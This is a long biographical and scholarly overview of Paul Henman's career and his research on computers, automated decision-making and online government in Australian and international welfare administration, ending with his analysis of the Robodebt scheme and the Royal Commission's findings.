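# Paul Henman: career and research on computers and automated decisions in government

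## Education, public service and university posts

Paul Henman is Professor of Digital Sociology and Social Policy at the University of Queensland (UQ) in Brisbane. He studies how governments' use of computers to run welfare affects the way staff reach decisions, how closely agencies watch claimants, and how policy changes once a computer can apply it. He trained as a computer scientist and then as a sociologist, before working as a public servant in the department he had written his doctorate about.

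Henman's career is of interest largely because he was studying computers in welfare before Robodebt made automated welfare decisions a national controversy in Australia. He published his first article on computers and social life in 1995 and finished his thesis on computers in Australian welfare in 1996. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government put the scheme forward as a budget measure in 2015 and began it that year. The scheme used data-matching (comparing records about the same person held by different agencies) and averaged annual income to raise alleged debts, many of which were not owed.

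The thesis concerned the Department of Social Security (DSS), which ran income support in Australia in the 1990s. Centrelink, now part of Services Australia, pays social security benefits today. In *The bane and benefits of computers in Australia's Department of Social Security*, Henman (1999) identified six uses of computers at the DSS: administering, automating, protecting, monitoring and evaluating policy, and modelling options for the future.

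Only some of that is automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. A model that estimates what a new family payment would cost is not ADM, because it doesn't decide anyone's claim. ADM doesn't require artificial intelligence. It includes programs that apply fixed rules, such as one that calculates a claimant's fortnightly rate from their recorded income and family circumstances. It also includes machine learning, where a system derives its own scoring from past cases and may estimate, for example, how likely someone is to stay unemployed.

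Henman wrote the Centre for Policy Futures' *Submission to UN digital technology, social protection and human rights* (2019) for a United Nations consultation. It describes how welfare agencies came to automate their work. Computers need clearly defined data and operations, so agencies began with accounting and record-keeping. They automated work that called for discretion much later, if at all, and in social assistance automation went along with more tightly codified rules. Henman thought these rules made decisions more consistent but left staff less able to respond to a person's particular circumstances. He noted that welfare rights movements had themselves wanted specified rights instead of discretionary charity. He also observed that staff and claimants often defer to a computer's decision even when it is wrong. If so, the words "help make" in the definition are important, because an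 official who always accepts the computer's answer adds little human judgement.

### Three qualifications from one university

Henman's University of Queensland (UQ) staff profile, *Professor Paul Henman*, lists a Bachelor (Honours) of Science (Advanced), a postgraduate diploma in education and a doctorate, all from UQ. According to the biographical note in Adler, Henman and colleagues (2005), in *Computerisation and E-Government in Social Security*, his honours degree was a prize-winning first in computer science, and his doctorate was in sociology. The 2019 submission dates the honours degree to 1989.

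Henman received his doctorate from UQ's Department of Anthropology and Sociology in 1996. The subtitle of his thesis, *Constructing families and disciplining bodies*, describes it as a socio-technical study of computers, policy and governance in the DSS. The earliest work UQ lists for him, an article on the role of computers in "texturing" small social settings, was published the year before he received the degree.

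The university gives no date for the education diploma, so it is unclear whether Henman earned it in the seven years between the honours degree and the doctorate.

### Inside the department, 1996–99

After his doctorate, Henman worked for the organisation he had been studying. Adler and colleagues' note lists him as a senior policy analyst at the DSS from 1996 to 1999. The 2019 submission gives the same years but calls him a policy analyst. Both accounts are biographies attached to his own publications, so they are not quite independent of each other.

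The addresses on his journal articles offer a partial check on the other accounts. *Computer Technology* (Henman, 1997), a paper on computers as political players in the making of social policy, still gave his address as the UQ department in July 1997, when by those accounts he had already joined the DSS. Most likely he had submitted the paper from the university and it took time to be published. He signed the 1999 article from the Australian Department of Social Security, which is the best direct evidence that he worked there.

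The article is also slightly unusual for an academic journal because Henman was still an official, or about to leave, when he published this critical account of his own department. He based it on documents and case studies of two new DSS policies. Readers may reasonably credit him with knowing the department, but may also wonder how freely an employee could write about it. The article was hardly promotional, though. He concluded, among other things, that computers had extended administrative practices into new areas instead of making administration more efficient.

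*Paul Henman*, his profile page at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), where he now holds a senior role, describes him as having worked in the Australian Public Service, "where he asked too many 'career-limiting questions'". This joke is most of the evidence for how he got on there. The page gives no examples of the questions, and the line is too little to show that he quarrelled with the department over computers or that it pushed him out. The page also places the job before his academic career, which is true of his university posts but not of his research, since by 1996 he had a doctorate and a published article.

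In the 2019 submission, Henman said more soberly that those years gave him insight into how governments, policy, administration and service delivery operate. He linked them to his later regular contributions to public inquiries, including the Australian Law Reform Commission's 2003 inquiry into genetic testing, the Government 2.0 Taskforce of 2009 and a parliamentary committee's 2018 inquiry into an identity-matching bill.

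### Edinburgh and Macquarie, 1999–2004

Between working at the DSS and taking a post at his old university, Henman held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Edinburgh in 1999 and then a research fellowship at Macquarie University in Sydney until 2004.

Henman's connection with Edinburgh came from his PhD thesis. Michael Adler, Professor of Socio-Legal Studies there, had worked with Roy Sainsbury on the social implications of the Operational Strategy, an early attempt by the British government to computerise its entire social security system. By Adler's account in the 2005 report, that research led to an invitation to examine Henman's thesis, and then to their collaboration. They began collecting data for an international survey in mid-2000, with funding from IBM's British company, Macquarie, a Menzies Research Centre fellowship and later the IBM Center for The Business of Government.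 They were publishing together by 2001. In 2024 Henman contributed a chapter on fairness and ethical AI in government to a book of essays in Adler's honour.

At Macquarie he worked with Mitchell Dean, a sociologist known for writing on governmentality, Michel Foucault's term for the techniques and ways of thinking by which people are governed. Henman and Dean spent three years studying electronic government in Australia's social security, taxation and health sectors, with funding from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds much of the country's university research. Adler and colleagues described the study in July 2005 as recently completed, so it probably continued after Henman left Sydney. He had also compared the administrative technologies of welfare and banking in Britain and Australia across the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

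### Return to Queensland

UQ appointed Henman in 2004, and in 2005 he was Lecturer in Social Policy in its School of Social Work and Applied Human Sciences. Alongside his research on computers, he did a good deal of early work there on the cost of raising children. Adler and colleagues singled out his work on the costs to separated parents of regular contact with children who live elsewhere. By mid-2005 this expertise had brought him requests for more than 60 expert reports in legal compensation cases and a place on a ministerial taskforce on child support reform.

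The university's list of his grants shows that he pursued both lines of research at the same time. In 2004 the IBM Center funded the social security comparison, and he had a start-up grant to estimate the cost of raising children with disabilities. In 2005 the Department of Family and Community Services paid for an update of the costs of children using budget standards, a method that prices the goods and services a household needs to reach a given standard of living. From 2006 he had three years of early-career funding for research on electronic government. From 2011 he held two ARC grants, one to compare the institutions behind electronic government in different countries and one to study performance measurement. He was still working on family costs in 2015, when Western Australia's child protection department funded him to estimate the cost of caring for children living away from home.

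By 2012 he was Associate Professor of Social Policy in the School of Social Work and Human Services, the title he gave in *The power of e-government*, a 2012 essay in a Danish journal. The university's profile does not list his past ranks, so it does not show when between July 2005 and 2012 he was promoted, or whether he was first a senior lecturer, the usual intermediate rank at Australian universities.

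### The Centre for Policy Futures and CSIRO

In August 2017 the University of Queensland opened a Centre for Policy Futures to bring its research closer to policy practice. The university's *New Centre for Policy Futures* reported that the centre soon had a significant funding agreement with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Henman joined the centre as Principal Research Fellow, most likely in 2018, since the centre expected to appoint most of its researchers early that year, according to its *Annual Report 2017*. An undated notice from the centre named him as the university's lead researcher on the alliance with CSIRO and described a colleague's fellowship as running until April 2019, but it does not confirm when he was appointed.

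The alliance studied responsible innovation, which means working out the benefits, risks and uncertainties of a new technology for society, and how to regulate it, while scientists are still developing it. CSIRO dates the collaboration from 22 December 2017 to 30 March 2024 and lists three lines of inquiry: the many dimensions of risk, trust in emerging technologies, and whether institutions can seize the opportunities and manage the dangers. The research extended far beyond welfare computing. One postdoctoral fellow worked on the regulation of synthetic biology for sustainable agriculture, and doctoral students studied digital farming in rural communities, technologies for mental health, the ethics of big data in personalised health, and probabilistic decisions in environmental management.

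Much of the money went to people at the start of their careers. CSIRO counts two postdoctoral fellowships and four doctoral scholarships, while Henman, in his 2019 submission, mentions eight PhD students on projects connected with the collaboration. The two figures need not conflict, since a student can work on a project without holding one of its scholarships. At least one scholar kept working with Henman after the formal programme ended. Farzad Jahedi, who worked on mental health technology, published a review with him in 2024 of how digital psychological interventions for young people deal with diversity.

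By his own description, Henman led the partnership in June 2019. ICEGOV's *Paul Henman*, an undated speaker biography from an international conference on electronic government, describes him as leading a "multi-year multi-million dollar collaboration" with the agency. However, CSIRO's list of the team names Allison Fish for UQ and omits Henman. Fish probably took over before the project ended, but CSIRO gives no date for a handover.

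The submission to the United Nations, dated 27 June 2019, is Henman's clearest statement at this stage of his career of what governments should do about computer-made decisions. He wanted the law to give them the same status as human decisions, because if a legal system recognises only decisions by officials, a claimant refused by a program may have nothing to appeal against. He asked for a clear chain of responsibility behind every digital decision and a right to an explanation, whatever the mix of human and machine. He argued that governments should not buy commercial decision systems unless the public can scrutinise the algorithms or someone independent can verify them, because agencies too often deflect responsibility by citing commercial confidentiality.

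He thought the largest threat to human rights was the low standing of certain claimants, rather than the software. The old division between deserving and undeserving poor, he argued, drives whether an agency uses technology to support people or to control them. His strongest example was an Australian family benefit whose recipients were treated differently depending on whether they received it through the social security system or the tax system. Because the benefit was the same in both systems, this is better evidence than a comparison of pensioners with the unemployed, whose payments carry different conditions. Some of his remedies therefore had nothing to do with computers. He proposed a minimum payment that no fine for non-compliance could reduce, and he distinguished it from a universal basic income because people would still have to show that they were eligible.

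The document is a position paper and should be judged as one. Henman wrote that he had summarised more than twenty years of research in it instead of answering with case studies, and most of the works in its bibliography are his own.

He was still an associate professor when he submitted it, but his title had changed from social policy in 2012 to Associate Professor of Digital Sociology and Social Policy, in the School of Social Science. The university's pages do not date his promotion to full professor, but it came between the middle of 2019 and 2023, when he used the new rank in the title of a submission to the royal commission on Robodebt. One university page, also titled *Professor Paul Henman*, lists him as both professor and Principal Research Fellow, so he kept his role at the policy centre after the promotion.

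## Studies of computers in social security and of government on the web

Henman first studied one department, then compared 13 countries, and by 2012 was mapping thousands of government websites. Much of this work bears on whether computers only help a government carry out its policies faster or also change which policies it adopts.

### One department, 1995–99

Henman called his doctoral thesis on the DSS a socio-technical study, a term for research that treats machines, staff and rules as parts of one system and doesn't treat technology or politics as the sole cause. The title, *Constructing families and disciplining bodies*, seems to refer to two effects. A benefits agency has to define a family before it can pay one, and once that definition is stored as database fields, officials see families in those terms. "Disciplining" is Foucault's word for how institutions shape people's conduct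 by watching, measuring and correcting them.

Henman later cited his 1995 article on small social settings, along with other writers' work, to support the view that digital computers favour a picture of the world as separate, countable units that a machine can process in sequence.

The 1997 article probably draws on the thesis, since both concern the same agency. Henman complained in it that policy researchers ignored technology and so reinforced the popular belief that it is a neutral tool. He argued that the DSS's computers were "political players" because their records made parts of social life visible to officials, who could then try to govern those parts, and because they made some policies workable for the first time. Computers also took over work from bureaucrats and helped the department monitor its clients. He argued that computers led to more frequent policy changes, less staff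 discretion, and more complex and narrowly targeted policies. He later used the argument again when he wrote about Robodebt.

One of his later examples shows how a policy can depend on computers. In *Digital Social Policy*, Henman (2022) mentioned governments that take child benefit away from parents whose children play truant or have not had their vaccinations. Under such a rule, a school or clinic records each child's attendance or injections, and the benefits agency matches the child to a parent in its own records. A program then checks the child's record against the rule and stops the payment if the child doesn't meet it. A minister could have thought of this in 1950, but it would have been too expensive without computers, because staff would have had to collect and read a certificate for every child in the country.

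Henman concluded from the two case studies in his 1999 article that the technology's flexibility had contributed to more complex policies, and that a computer-dependent culture was emerging in which quantitative practices dominated qualitative ones. His distinction between productivity and efficiency is the most useful part. Suppose a computer halves the time needed to review a claim. The department can then cut its reviewing staff and save money, or keep them and review twice as many claims. Henman thought the DSS had done something closer to the second. In 2022 he still held that higher productivity need not mean lower costs, citing his own work from 1996.

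Case studies of this kind are good evidence of how a computer made a particular policy easier to design or run. They are weaker evidence of how much of the new complexity the computers caused, because a government that already wanted tighter targeting might have bought the computers for that purpose.

Few researchers in Henman's field were studying computers. For *Digital Social Policy*, he searched four leading social policy journals for papers with "digital", "computer", "automation", "electronic" or "ICT" in the title, abstract or keywords. He found 22 published by the end of 2021. The first, from 1977, was by Michael Adler and a co-author, and the next was Henman's 1997 article. A keyword search will miss papers that discuss computers in other terms, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 years.

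### Asking experts in 13 countries

Adler and Henman conducted their survey to find out whether other countries resembled Australia. They could not study every system in depth, so they emailed questionnaires to experts. In each country they looked for one insider, who worked for the government or a social security institution, and one outsider, usually an independent researcher or consultant. In 2000 they recruited 23 people in 13 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. They dropped Italy because nobody there would take part. A follow-up in late 2004 had 14 informants in ten countries, with two informants in only four of them.

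Where two informants disagreed, Adler and colleagues used the average as the country's answer. They attached a "health warning" to the results, because each country's figures reflect the opinions of two people at most, and sometimes of one. In 2000 the Canadian informants said that computers fully handled the payment of benefits, but in 2004 the answer was that they did so only partly, though Canada had presumably not become less computerised. Adler and colleagues attributed such reversals to differences of opinion among informants, which means that small changes between the two rounds are very weak evidence of real change.

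The larger patterns are more believable. Informants rated the effects of computers between 1985 and 2000 on a scale from −2 (greatly decreased) to +2 (greatly increased). They rated the production of statistics highest, at 1.54, followed by the speed of decisions on new claims at 1.42. Consistency scored 1.31. They rated staff numbers as having decreased, at −0.65.

Informants' answers only partly supported Henman's claims about policy in the DSS. Australian informants said that computers had greatly increased the government's ability to introduce new policies, and that policy now changed much more often. Finland's informant reported the same gain in ability but said that policy changed less often. Informants in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom thought computers had made new policies harder to introduce, perhaps because old systems handled radical reforms badly. Informants in nine countries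 agreed that computing considerations constrained the timing of policy changes. The 1997 argument therefore seems to describe Australia fairly well, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Most informants said means-testing had increased, while those in Denmark, Norway and the United States saw no change. Adler and colleagues concluded that computers enlarge a state's capacity to means-test but politicians decide whether to use it.

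Informants in 11 of the 13 countries agreed that their governments had used computers to automate decisions. The questionnaires listed "automating decision making" as a possible aim for 2000 and again for 2000–2004, but no country placed it among its top three. Governments wanted productivity, lower costs and faster service, and they appear to have automated decisions to achieve those aims.

Informants from 11 countries said that neither claimants nor their representatives had helped to design the systems, and informants from the other two were neutral. Only the British and American informants said that outsiders such as lawyers or welfare rights workers could obtain a copy of the program that made the decisions. Six countries, including Australia, gave higher priority to finding overpayments than to finding underpayments, and five did not.

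Most informants in the first round, in 2000, thought computers had saved as much as governments predicted. In the second round, in 2004, only France, of the eight countries that answered, said the same. The drop is steep, although the second round covered fewer countries and a much shorter period.

### Six ideas of a fair decision

The most original part of the survey concerned procedural justice, the fairness of how an agency reaches a decision rather than of the decision itself. Two decades earlier, the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had set out three models of it in *Bureaucratic Justice*: bureaucracy, professionalism and legality. Adler and Henman added managerialism, consumerism and markets to reflect more recent changes in public services. They gave each model two indicators and asked informants how important each was in their country, and whether computers had made it more or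 less important.

| Model | What makes the process fair | Indicators | Reported effect of computers, 1985–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | Rules treat like cases alike | Well-defined rules; internal review | Stronger in all countries |
| Professionalism | An expert judges the claimant's needs | Discretion over eligibility; a second opinion | Weaker or unchanged in most |
| Legality | Claimants have rights and can go to an independent adjudicator | Emphasis on rights; independent appeals | Little or none |
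| Managerialism | Managers have the freedom to meet targets | Performance targets; performance indicators | Stronger in ten countries |
| Consumerism | Claimants take part in decisions | Customer charters; active involvement | Small and mixed |
| Markets | Providers compete | Non-government providers; choice of provider | Stronger in most |

The bureaucratic model was already strong everywhere, and computers strengthened it further. Almost all of the change came from one of its two indicators, the use of well-defined rules for assessing entitlement, which informants said had increased. The other indicator, internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its decision for a claimant, hardly changed.

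Professionalism declined the most. Denmark and the Netherlands were exceptions, where informants said that staff had gained discretion. Adler and colleagues suggested that computers there gave staff better information instead of deciding for them. If they were right, the loss of discretion elsewhere was a design choice, a more hopeful conclusion than the Australian studies supported. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only a handful of informants in two countries.

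Computers affected managerialism at least as much as any other model, including bureaucracy. Systems that process claims also count them, and managers can turn the counts into targets. Adler and colleagues added that managerialism had other causes too. They were surprised that the English-speaking countries, known for advocating markets, made little use of competing providers in social security, while Belgium, with its long tradition of separate insurance funds, made more.

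Henman and Adler returned to the data in 2003 to compare what governments had wanted from computers with what they got. Governments' highest priority was control of staff, closely followed by control of claimants and of the administrative process, and there was little sign that they aimed to empower staff or claimants. Countries with strong trade unions were less inclined to use computers to control staff. Outcomes roughly matched intentions across the 13 countries as a whole, but matched them poorly within individual countries.

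### Mapping government by its links

Henman, Ackland and Graham observed in *Social Policy on the web* that people traditionally picture government as a parliament or a benefits office but increasingly experience it through the internet. Robert Ackland worked at the Australian National University (ANU), and Tim Graham, a sociologist with a computing background, began the project at UQ and later moved to ANU. The three researchers used software to collect links from web pages, so they needed no informants. The links show which sites the people who run websites have thought worth pointing to.

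For *Networks of Communities and Communities of Networks in Online Government*, Henman, Ackland and Graham started with 75 British government sites: national departments, Scottish and Welsh bodies, the Greater London Authority and a selection of local councils. In September 2012 a program visited up to 1,500 pages on each site and recorded every outgoing link. Crawling a site doesn't reveal which pages link to it, so the researchers got the incoming links from the search engine Blekko. They then collected the links between the newly discovered pages and merged all pages with the same domain name into a single site. This gave them more than 19,000 websites and 135,000 links.

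They used an algorithm called Infomap to find structure in the links between sites. It simulates a walker who moves from site to site by following links at random. If a site links to one site 100 times and to another only once, the walker is far more likely to go to the first. A group of sites counts as a community if the walker keeps moving around within it before leaving.

Infomap found 996 communities, most of them tiny. The top 50 accounted for about 90% of the walker's movement. The most important, at 9%, was a mix of news, blogs and reference sites, including Wikipedia, WordPress, the *Guardian* and the government's data.gov.uk. Social media came next with 7%, ahead of health. Some communities centred on a policy area, such as policing, and others on a place, such as London or Scotland. Government sites were a minority even on government's own subjects. They made up 29% of the health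 community, their largest share in any of the top 25, and about 8% of the whole network.

The map has limits, several of which Henman and colleagues acknowledged. It shows links between sites rather than traffic, so "flow" here means the movements of an imaginary walker, not of actual citizens. The researchers also had to name the communities themselves, and some were so mixed that they were given a double label. They concluded that British government sites cluster in the most important communities, but this is less impressive than it seems because they had built the network outward from government sites. Northern Ireland's portal came only fourth in the 36th community, and they acknowledged that this could be because it was not among the 75 starting points.

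In late 2012 they repeated the exercise for Australia, again from 75 sites, spread over the federal government, three states and 12 local councils. In *The web ecology of the online state*, Henman and Graham reported a network of 15,344 websites, of which 50.7% were commercial and 14.6% governmental. The governmental share is not directly comparable with Britain's 8%, because the British figure counts only British government sites, while the Australian one covers any site with a government address. The term "web ecology" refers to the idea that a site's importance depends on the sites around it, as a species depends on its habitat. Henman and Graham (2020) later argued for this perspective in *The structure of the online state*, published in a journal on government information.

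### The portal against the search engine

Henman and colleagues used the maps to examine government web portals, the large sites meant to give access to all public services. They called it reassuring for the government that, in the British map, each of the three national portals was the most important site in its community. A new portal, GOV.UK, began to replace the main one, Direct.gov.uk, the month after the crawl.

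From 2017, an ARC grant funded a project on portals as "new government actors". In *Towards a taxonomy of government webportals*, Henman and Graham compared the size and shape of the portals in Australia, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assumed that each government was trying to place its portal at the centre of the surrounding web. Graham, Dai and Henman (2021) collected the underlying data by recording all of each portal's internal pages and the outside pages directly linked to them. They did most of the crawling in late 2017 and early 2018 and added Finland in 2019.

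Henman and Graham (2018) tested whether a central government portal helps people find what they need. They asked participants to look up information about British public services, and compared those who used GOV.UK with those who used commercial search tools such as Google. They found mixed evidence that the portal made people more accurate and no evidence that it made them faster. They suggested that governments put less effort into big portals and more into small sites, each with a clear function, that search engines can find easily and officials can change without rebuilding everything.

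This is the only one of the web studies that observed people trying to get something done, so it is better evidence of usefulness than any map of links. However, it was a quasi-experiment, a design that usually lacks full random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Participants used either a portal or a search engine, so the study did not test the collection of small sites that Henman and Graham recommended. The two routes also overlap, since a Google search may well lead to a GOV.UK page.

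### Living costs and disability care

Henman's other social policy research has little to do with computers, though it shares his interest in how governments turn people's circumstances into figures. He estimated the cost of raising children, and made some of these estimates for the ministerial taskforce on child support. In 2008 he calculated what University of Queensland records call "equivalent salaries" for five Australian capital cities, meaning the pay that would buy a similar standard of living in each. In 2010 he began a project on whether to judge housing affordability by the money a household has left after paying for its home, instead of by the share of income that housing takes. He also worked with Michele Foster on disability research about people who need support for decades. According to the University of Queensland, an ARC grant from 2008 to 2011 funded a study of how to finance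 and manage lifetime care for adults with acquired disabilities and high care needs. From 2019 he was part of a project led from Griffith University on how to make the "complex interfaces" of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, Australia's system of individual funding for disability support, work.

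## Books on digital government and the analysis of Robodebt

Henman's case studies had suggested that the way one department administered its policies changed those policies. In his books, he tried to make this argument about government in general.

### The books

*Administering Welfare Reform* (2006), which Henman edited with Menno Fenger, is only partly about computers. From the 1980s many governments cut benefits, tightened eligibility and pressed unemployed people to find work, and scholars wrote at length about why. In their *Introduction*, Fenger and Henman argued that researchers had paid less attention to how the reforms were carried out, such as which organisations deliver the services and how they manage the work. They asked readers to see "policy as practice". For instance, if a government hires a private company to check that people on unemployment benefit are looking for work,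 claimants may notice a large change even though the benefit's rates and rules stay the same.

Henman supplied the theory in a chapter on governmentality. He proposed studying both "political rationalities", the ideas by which rulers make sense of governing, and "technologies of government", the practical means they use. On this view, contracts, performance targets and databases are as much a part of welfare reform as acts of parliament.

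Matagne, in *Book Review*, thought the book made a very convincing case for studying administration. However, he noted that the contributors of the empirical chapters had not used Henman's framework, so the editors had to fit the findings into it in their conclusion. This criticism is important because it means the book shows that research can be redescribed in terms of governmentality, but not that the concept helps anyone do research. Matagne added that the three chapters on front-line work all dealt with the United States, Australia and Britain, which have similar welfare systems, so their similar findings were unsurprising. Booksellers seldom quote unfavourable reviews, but one bookseller's page for *Administering Welfare Reform* quotes a warmer verdict from the journal *Public Administration*, which called it "a strong collection".

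Henman (2010) argued in *Governing Electronically* that information technology has altered public administration, policy and power, so it is more than a tool for carrying out what politicians have already decided. Henman discussed welfare, tax and health in turn, then wrote more generally about speed, conditionality, risk and complexity.

He had studied almost the same three sectors with Mitchell Dean, so the book probably draws on that project, although Dean is not a co-author. Dean's contribution is clearer in their joint papers. The University of Queensland lists a 2002 article on whether e-government had transformed "modes of rule", a 2004 conference paper on welfare administration, and their introduction to a journal issue they edited that year. In 2010 they published a chapter on what they called "standardized individuality". The phrase seems to describe a paradox of personalised services,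 in which an agency can tailor its treatment to each person only after recording the same data fields for everyone.

The publisher of *Governing Electronically* printed two endorsements, which are not independent reviews. Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute praised Henman for recognising "that technologies really matter". William Walters, a political sociologist, liked his insistence that modern government was "machinic long before the advent of computers". Walters's point limits the book's argument, because if governments already ran on files, forms and rules, computers extended an old way of governing rather than creating a new one.

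Henman and Alison Gable edited *Performing the State* (2018), a book on performance measurement in government. The title suggests a claim close to those of the earlier books, that measuring an agency's work changes that work, because staff adjust what they do to meet the measures. He and John Halligan are finishing *Digital Government in an Age of Disruption*, which compares countries by their institutions.

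### Finer groups and linked conditions

Governments have always divided people into groups, for example by age to decide who gets a state pension. Henman argued that computers let agencies divide people much more finely, and often by estimated risk instead of a known fact such as age. An agency might score new claimants on their risk of staying unemployed, being overpaid or breaking a rule. It could then offer one group early training, call another in for frequent interviews and leave a third alone. Henman applied this argument to unemployed people in Australia in *Targeted!* (2004), and discussed the ethics of treating people differently in a 2005 article on data profiling.

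In his 2019 submission to the United Nations, published by the Centre for Policy Futures, Henman accepted that targeting can direct help to those who most need it, but he objected to basing it on risk. A risk assessment judges someone's future from people with similar characteristics, not from that person's actual circumstances, and he argued that it can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a program gives one man a 31% chance of being unemployed in a year and his neighbour 29%, and the agency requires extra interviews for anyone above 30%. Only the first man has to attend, although the margin of error is probably wider than the gap between them.

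The objection about small differences is stronger. Human caseworkers also judge people by others they have known, and any cut-off, such as a pension age, treats two nearly identical people differently. But an agency knows a claimant's age exactly and can only guess at their risk.

Henman also worried about what agencies do with the groups. They can use fine targeting to direct coercion as easily as support, which leaves some claimants with far more of the burden of proving compliance. Targeting also needs a great deal of personal data, so it tends to increase surveillance. He gave the example of Australia's Cashless Debit Card, which reserved 80% of a person's income for certain shops and so let the government monitor their spending. He proposed a system that covers everyone, to varying degrees, so that services for the poor do not become "poor services".

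The "new conditionality" is his term for a different use of the same records. All benefits have conditions, and most follow from the purpose of the payment, such as having to look for work while on unemployment benefit. Under the new kind, a person's benefit depends on their behaviour in an unrelated system, as when a government stops child benefit because a child has missed school. The family still needs the money to feed the child, but the government withholds it to pressure them into sending the child to school.

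Henman developed the idea in a 2005 conference paper on the growth of conditionality, and used the term in a 2009 paper and in *Conditional citizenship?* (2011). In the submission, he insisted on distinguishing people who are not eligible for a payment from people who are eligible but have disobeyed. The linked databases that make such conditions affordable also blur this distinction. He thought that financial penalties for disobedience could breach Article 25 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on an adequate standard of living, and suggested that governments explore incentives instead.

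Henman's argument is about what a minimum income is for, and it would stand even if the penalties raised the vaccination rate. His submission offers no evidence on whether they do. A defender of the rules could reply that vaccination protects other people's children, and that a modest penalty may be enough to raise the rate.

### Four questions about Robodebt

Robodebt depended on data-matching between the tax office and Centrelink. In late 2016 journalists began to report that Centrelink was sending about 20,000 letters a week to current and former claimants about supposed discrepancies in their income. In the 2017 conference paper *The computer says 'DEBT'*, Henman asked whether the algorithm worked, how it changed administration, how it affected claimants and what part politics played. He relied on press reports, two official inquiries and his own knowledge of Centrelink, but did not have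 the program itself.

The system compared the two agencies' income figures and sent the person a notice of any difference to confirm or correct online. It then calculated a debt and began to recover it. Centrelink had automated several of these steps before, but officers had connected them and checked the results, whereas the new system ran the whole process without them.

Henman concluded that Robodebt did not work, mainly because it averaged people's income. Several Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the program took the tax office's figure for the whole year and divided it evenly across the year. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and live on benefits with no earnings for the other 13. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights in which they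 earned nothing.

In a simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The claimant correctly received A$600. From an imaginary income of A$1,000, the program would calculate a benefit of only A$150 and an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. Averaging also understates the person's income during the months of work, but this doesn't cancel the error, because they were not claiming then.

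Income averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same all year, and these people are the least likely to need a benefit for part of the year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford noted in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method suited students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

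Henman also described a cruder error, in which the program could count the same wages twice. A claimant might give Centrelink a café's trading name, while the café's owner reported wages to the tax office under a registered company name. The program could then treat the two names as two employers. Henman thought a more sophisticated program could have detected that they were one business.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, took a different view in April 2017. By Henman's account, the Ombudsman reported that the algorithm worked correctly when it had appropriate data, and used averages where data were missing. The two views do not fully contradict each other, because the Ombudsman was judging the arithmetic and Henman was judging the result against the Social Security Act. The program could get the right answer if a claimant entered every fortnight's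 pay, but otherwise it used an average that the Act did not allow.

Much therefore depended on how easily people could supply the missing figures. Henman's account of how the scheme was administered is more damaging than his account of the calculations. Claimants had 21 days to reply. If they did not, the system treated its own figure as correct and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% surcharge meant for people who had refused to cooperate. In the example above, the surcharge would add A$585. Of the 217,403 notices issued up to March 2017, more than 6,500 (about 3%) had gone to out-of-date addresses.

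Henman called this a reversal of the burden of proof, which normally falls on the agency claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, claimants had to show that they did not owe the money, with evidence of income from up to six years earlier, though Centrelink had advised people to keep such records for only six months. The program ignored payslips that Centrelink already held, and its notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt. According to press reports that Henman cited, managers told staff not to stop a debt even when they suspected a mistake, and to send people who came into an office back to the website.

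The people affected were often poor, ill or disabled. A Senate inquiry heard that some had paid debts they did not owe, and that others had gone without necessities or borrowed on credit cards to pay. Centrelink marked certain clients as vulnerable so that staff would take extra care with them, but early versions of the system ignored the mark. Journalists reported one man's suicide, which his family connected with the debt, though Henman described the connection as alleged.

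His last question was about politics. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for Centrelink, told critics in January 2017 that "the system is working and we will continue with that ...". It was working in the sense that the government had announced the scheme as a way to save money and it was raising debts in large numbers. Henman argued that this purpose had shaped the design. He wrote that Robodebt was "born as a political actor", much as he had called the department's computers political players 20 years earlier. He added that Centrelink had released personal information about people who complained in public, which is hard to explain as a technical fault.

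### The Royal Commission and the "techno-failure"

The government kept the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, set up in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Act. These findings settle the 2017 disagreement over the algorithm largely in Henman's favour.

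Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). She put much of the blame on people. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her dismay at the lengths to which public servants went to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and at "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* also records her criticism of politicians' attitudes to people on welfare, and her view that welfare fraud was minuscule. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

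Henman made a submission to the inquiry in his own name, separate from his research centre's. The *Document library* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates it 7 July 2023, the day Holmes delivered her report. The Commission published submissions without endorsing them.

He returned to the subject in *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure* (2025). As its title indicates, the article explains Robodebt through "cultures" rather than technology. "Useful idiots" is an old political insult for people who serve a cause without understanding it.

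The denial is a change of emphasis from Henman's 2017 paper, in which he began with the algorithm's mistakes and suggested how a programmer might have avoided one of them. It is less clear that he changed his mind, since he ended that paper by calling Robodebt a political design from the start. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), in *Robodebt*, classified the scheme as an information systems failure, but they too examined its political sponsors and the society around it. Their disagreement with Henman may be partly about what counts as a system.

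The history favours the 2025 title. A government can correct a programming error once it discovers it, but this government defended averaging for about three years after public criticism began. The 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) also fit that reading. Only two deal directly with automated decision-making and two with data-matching, while 13 concern government lawyers and the handling of legal advice.

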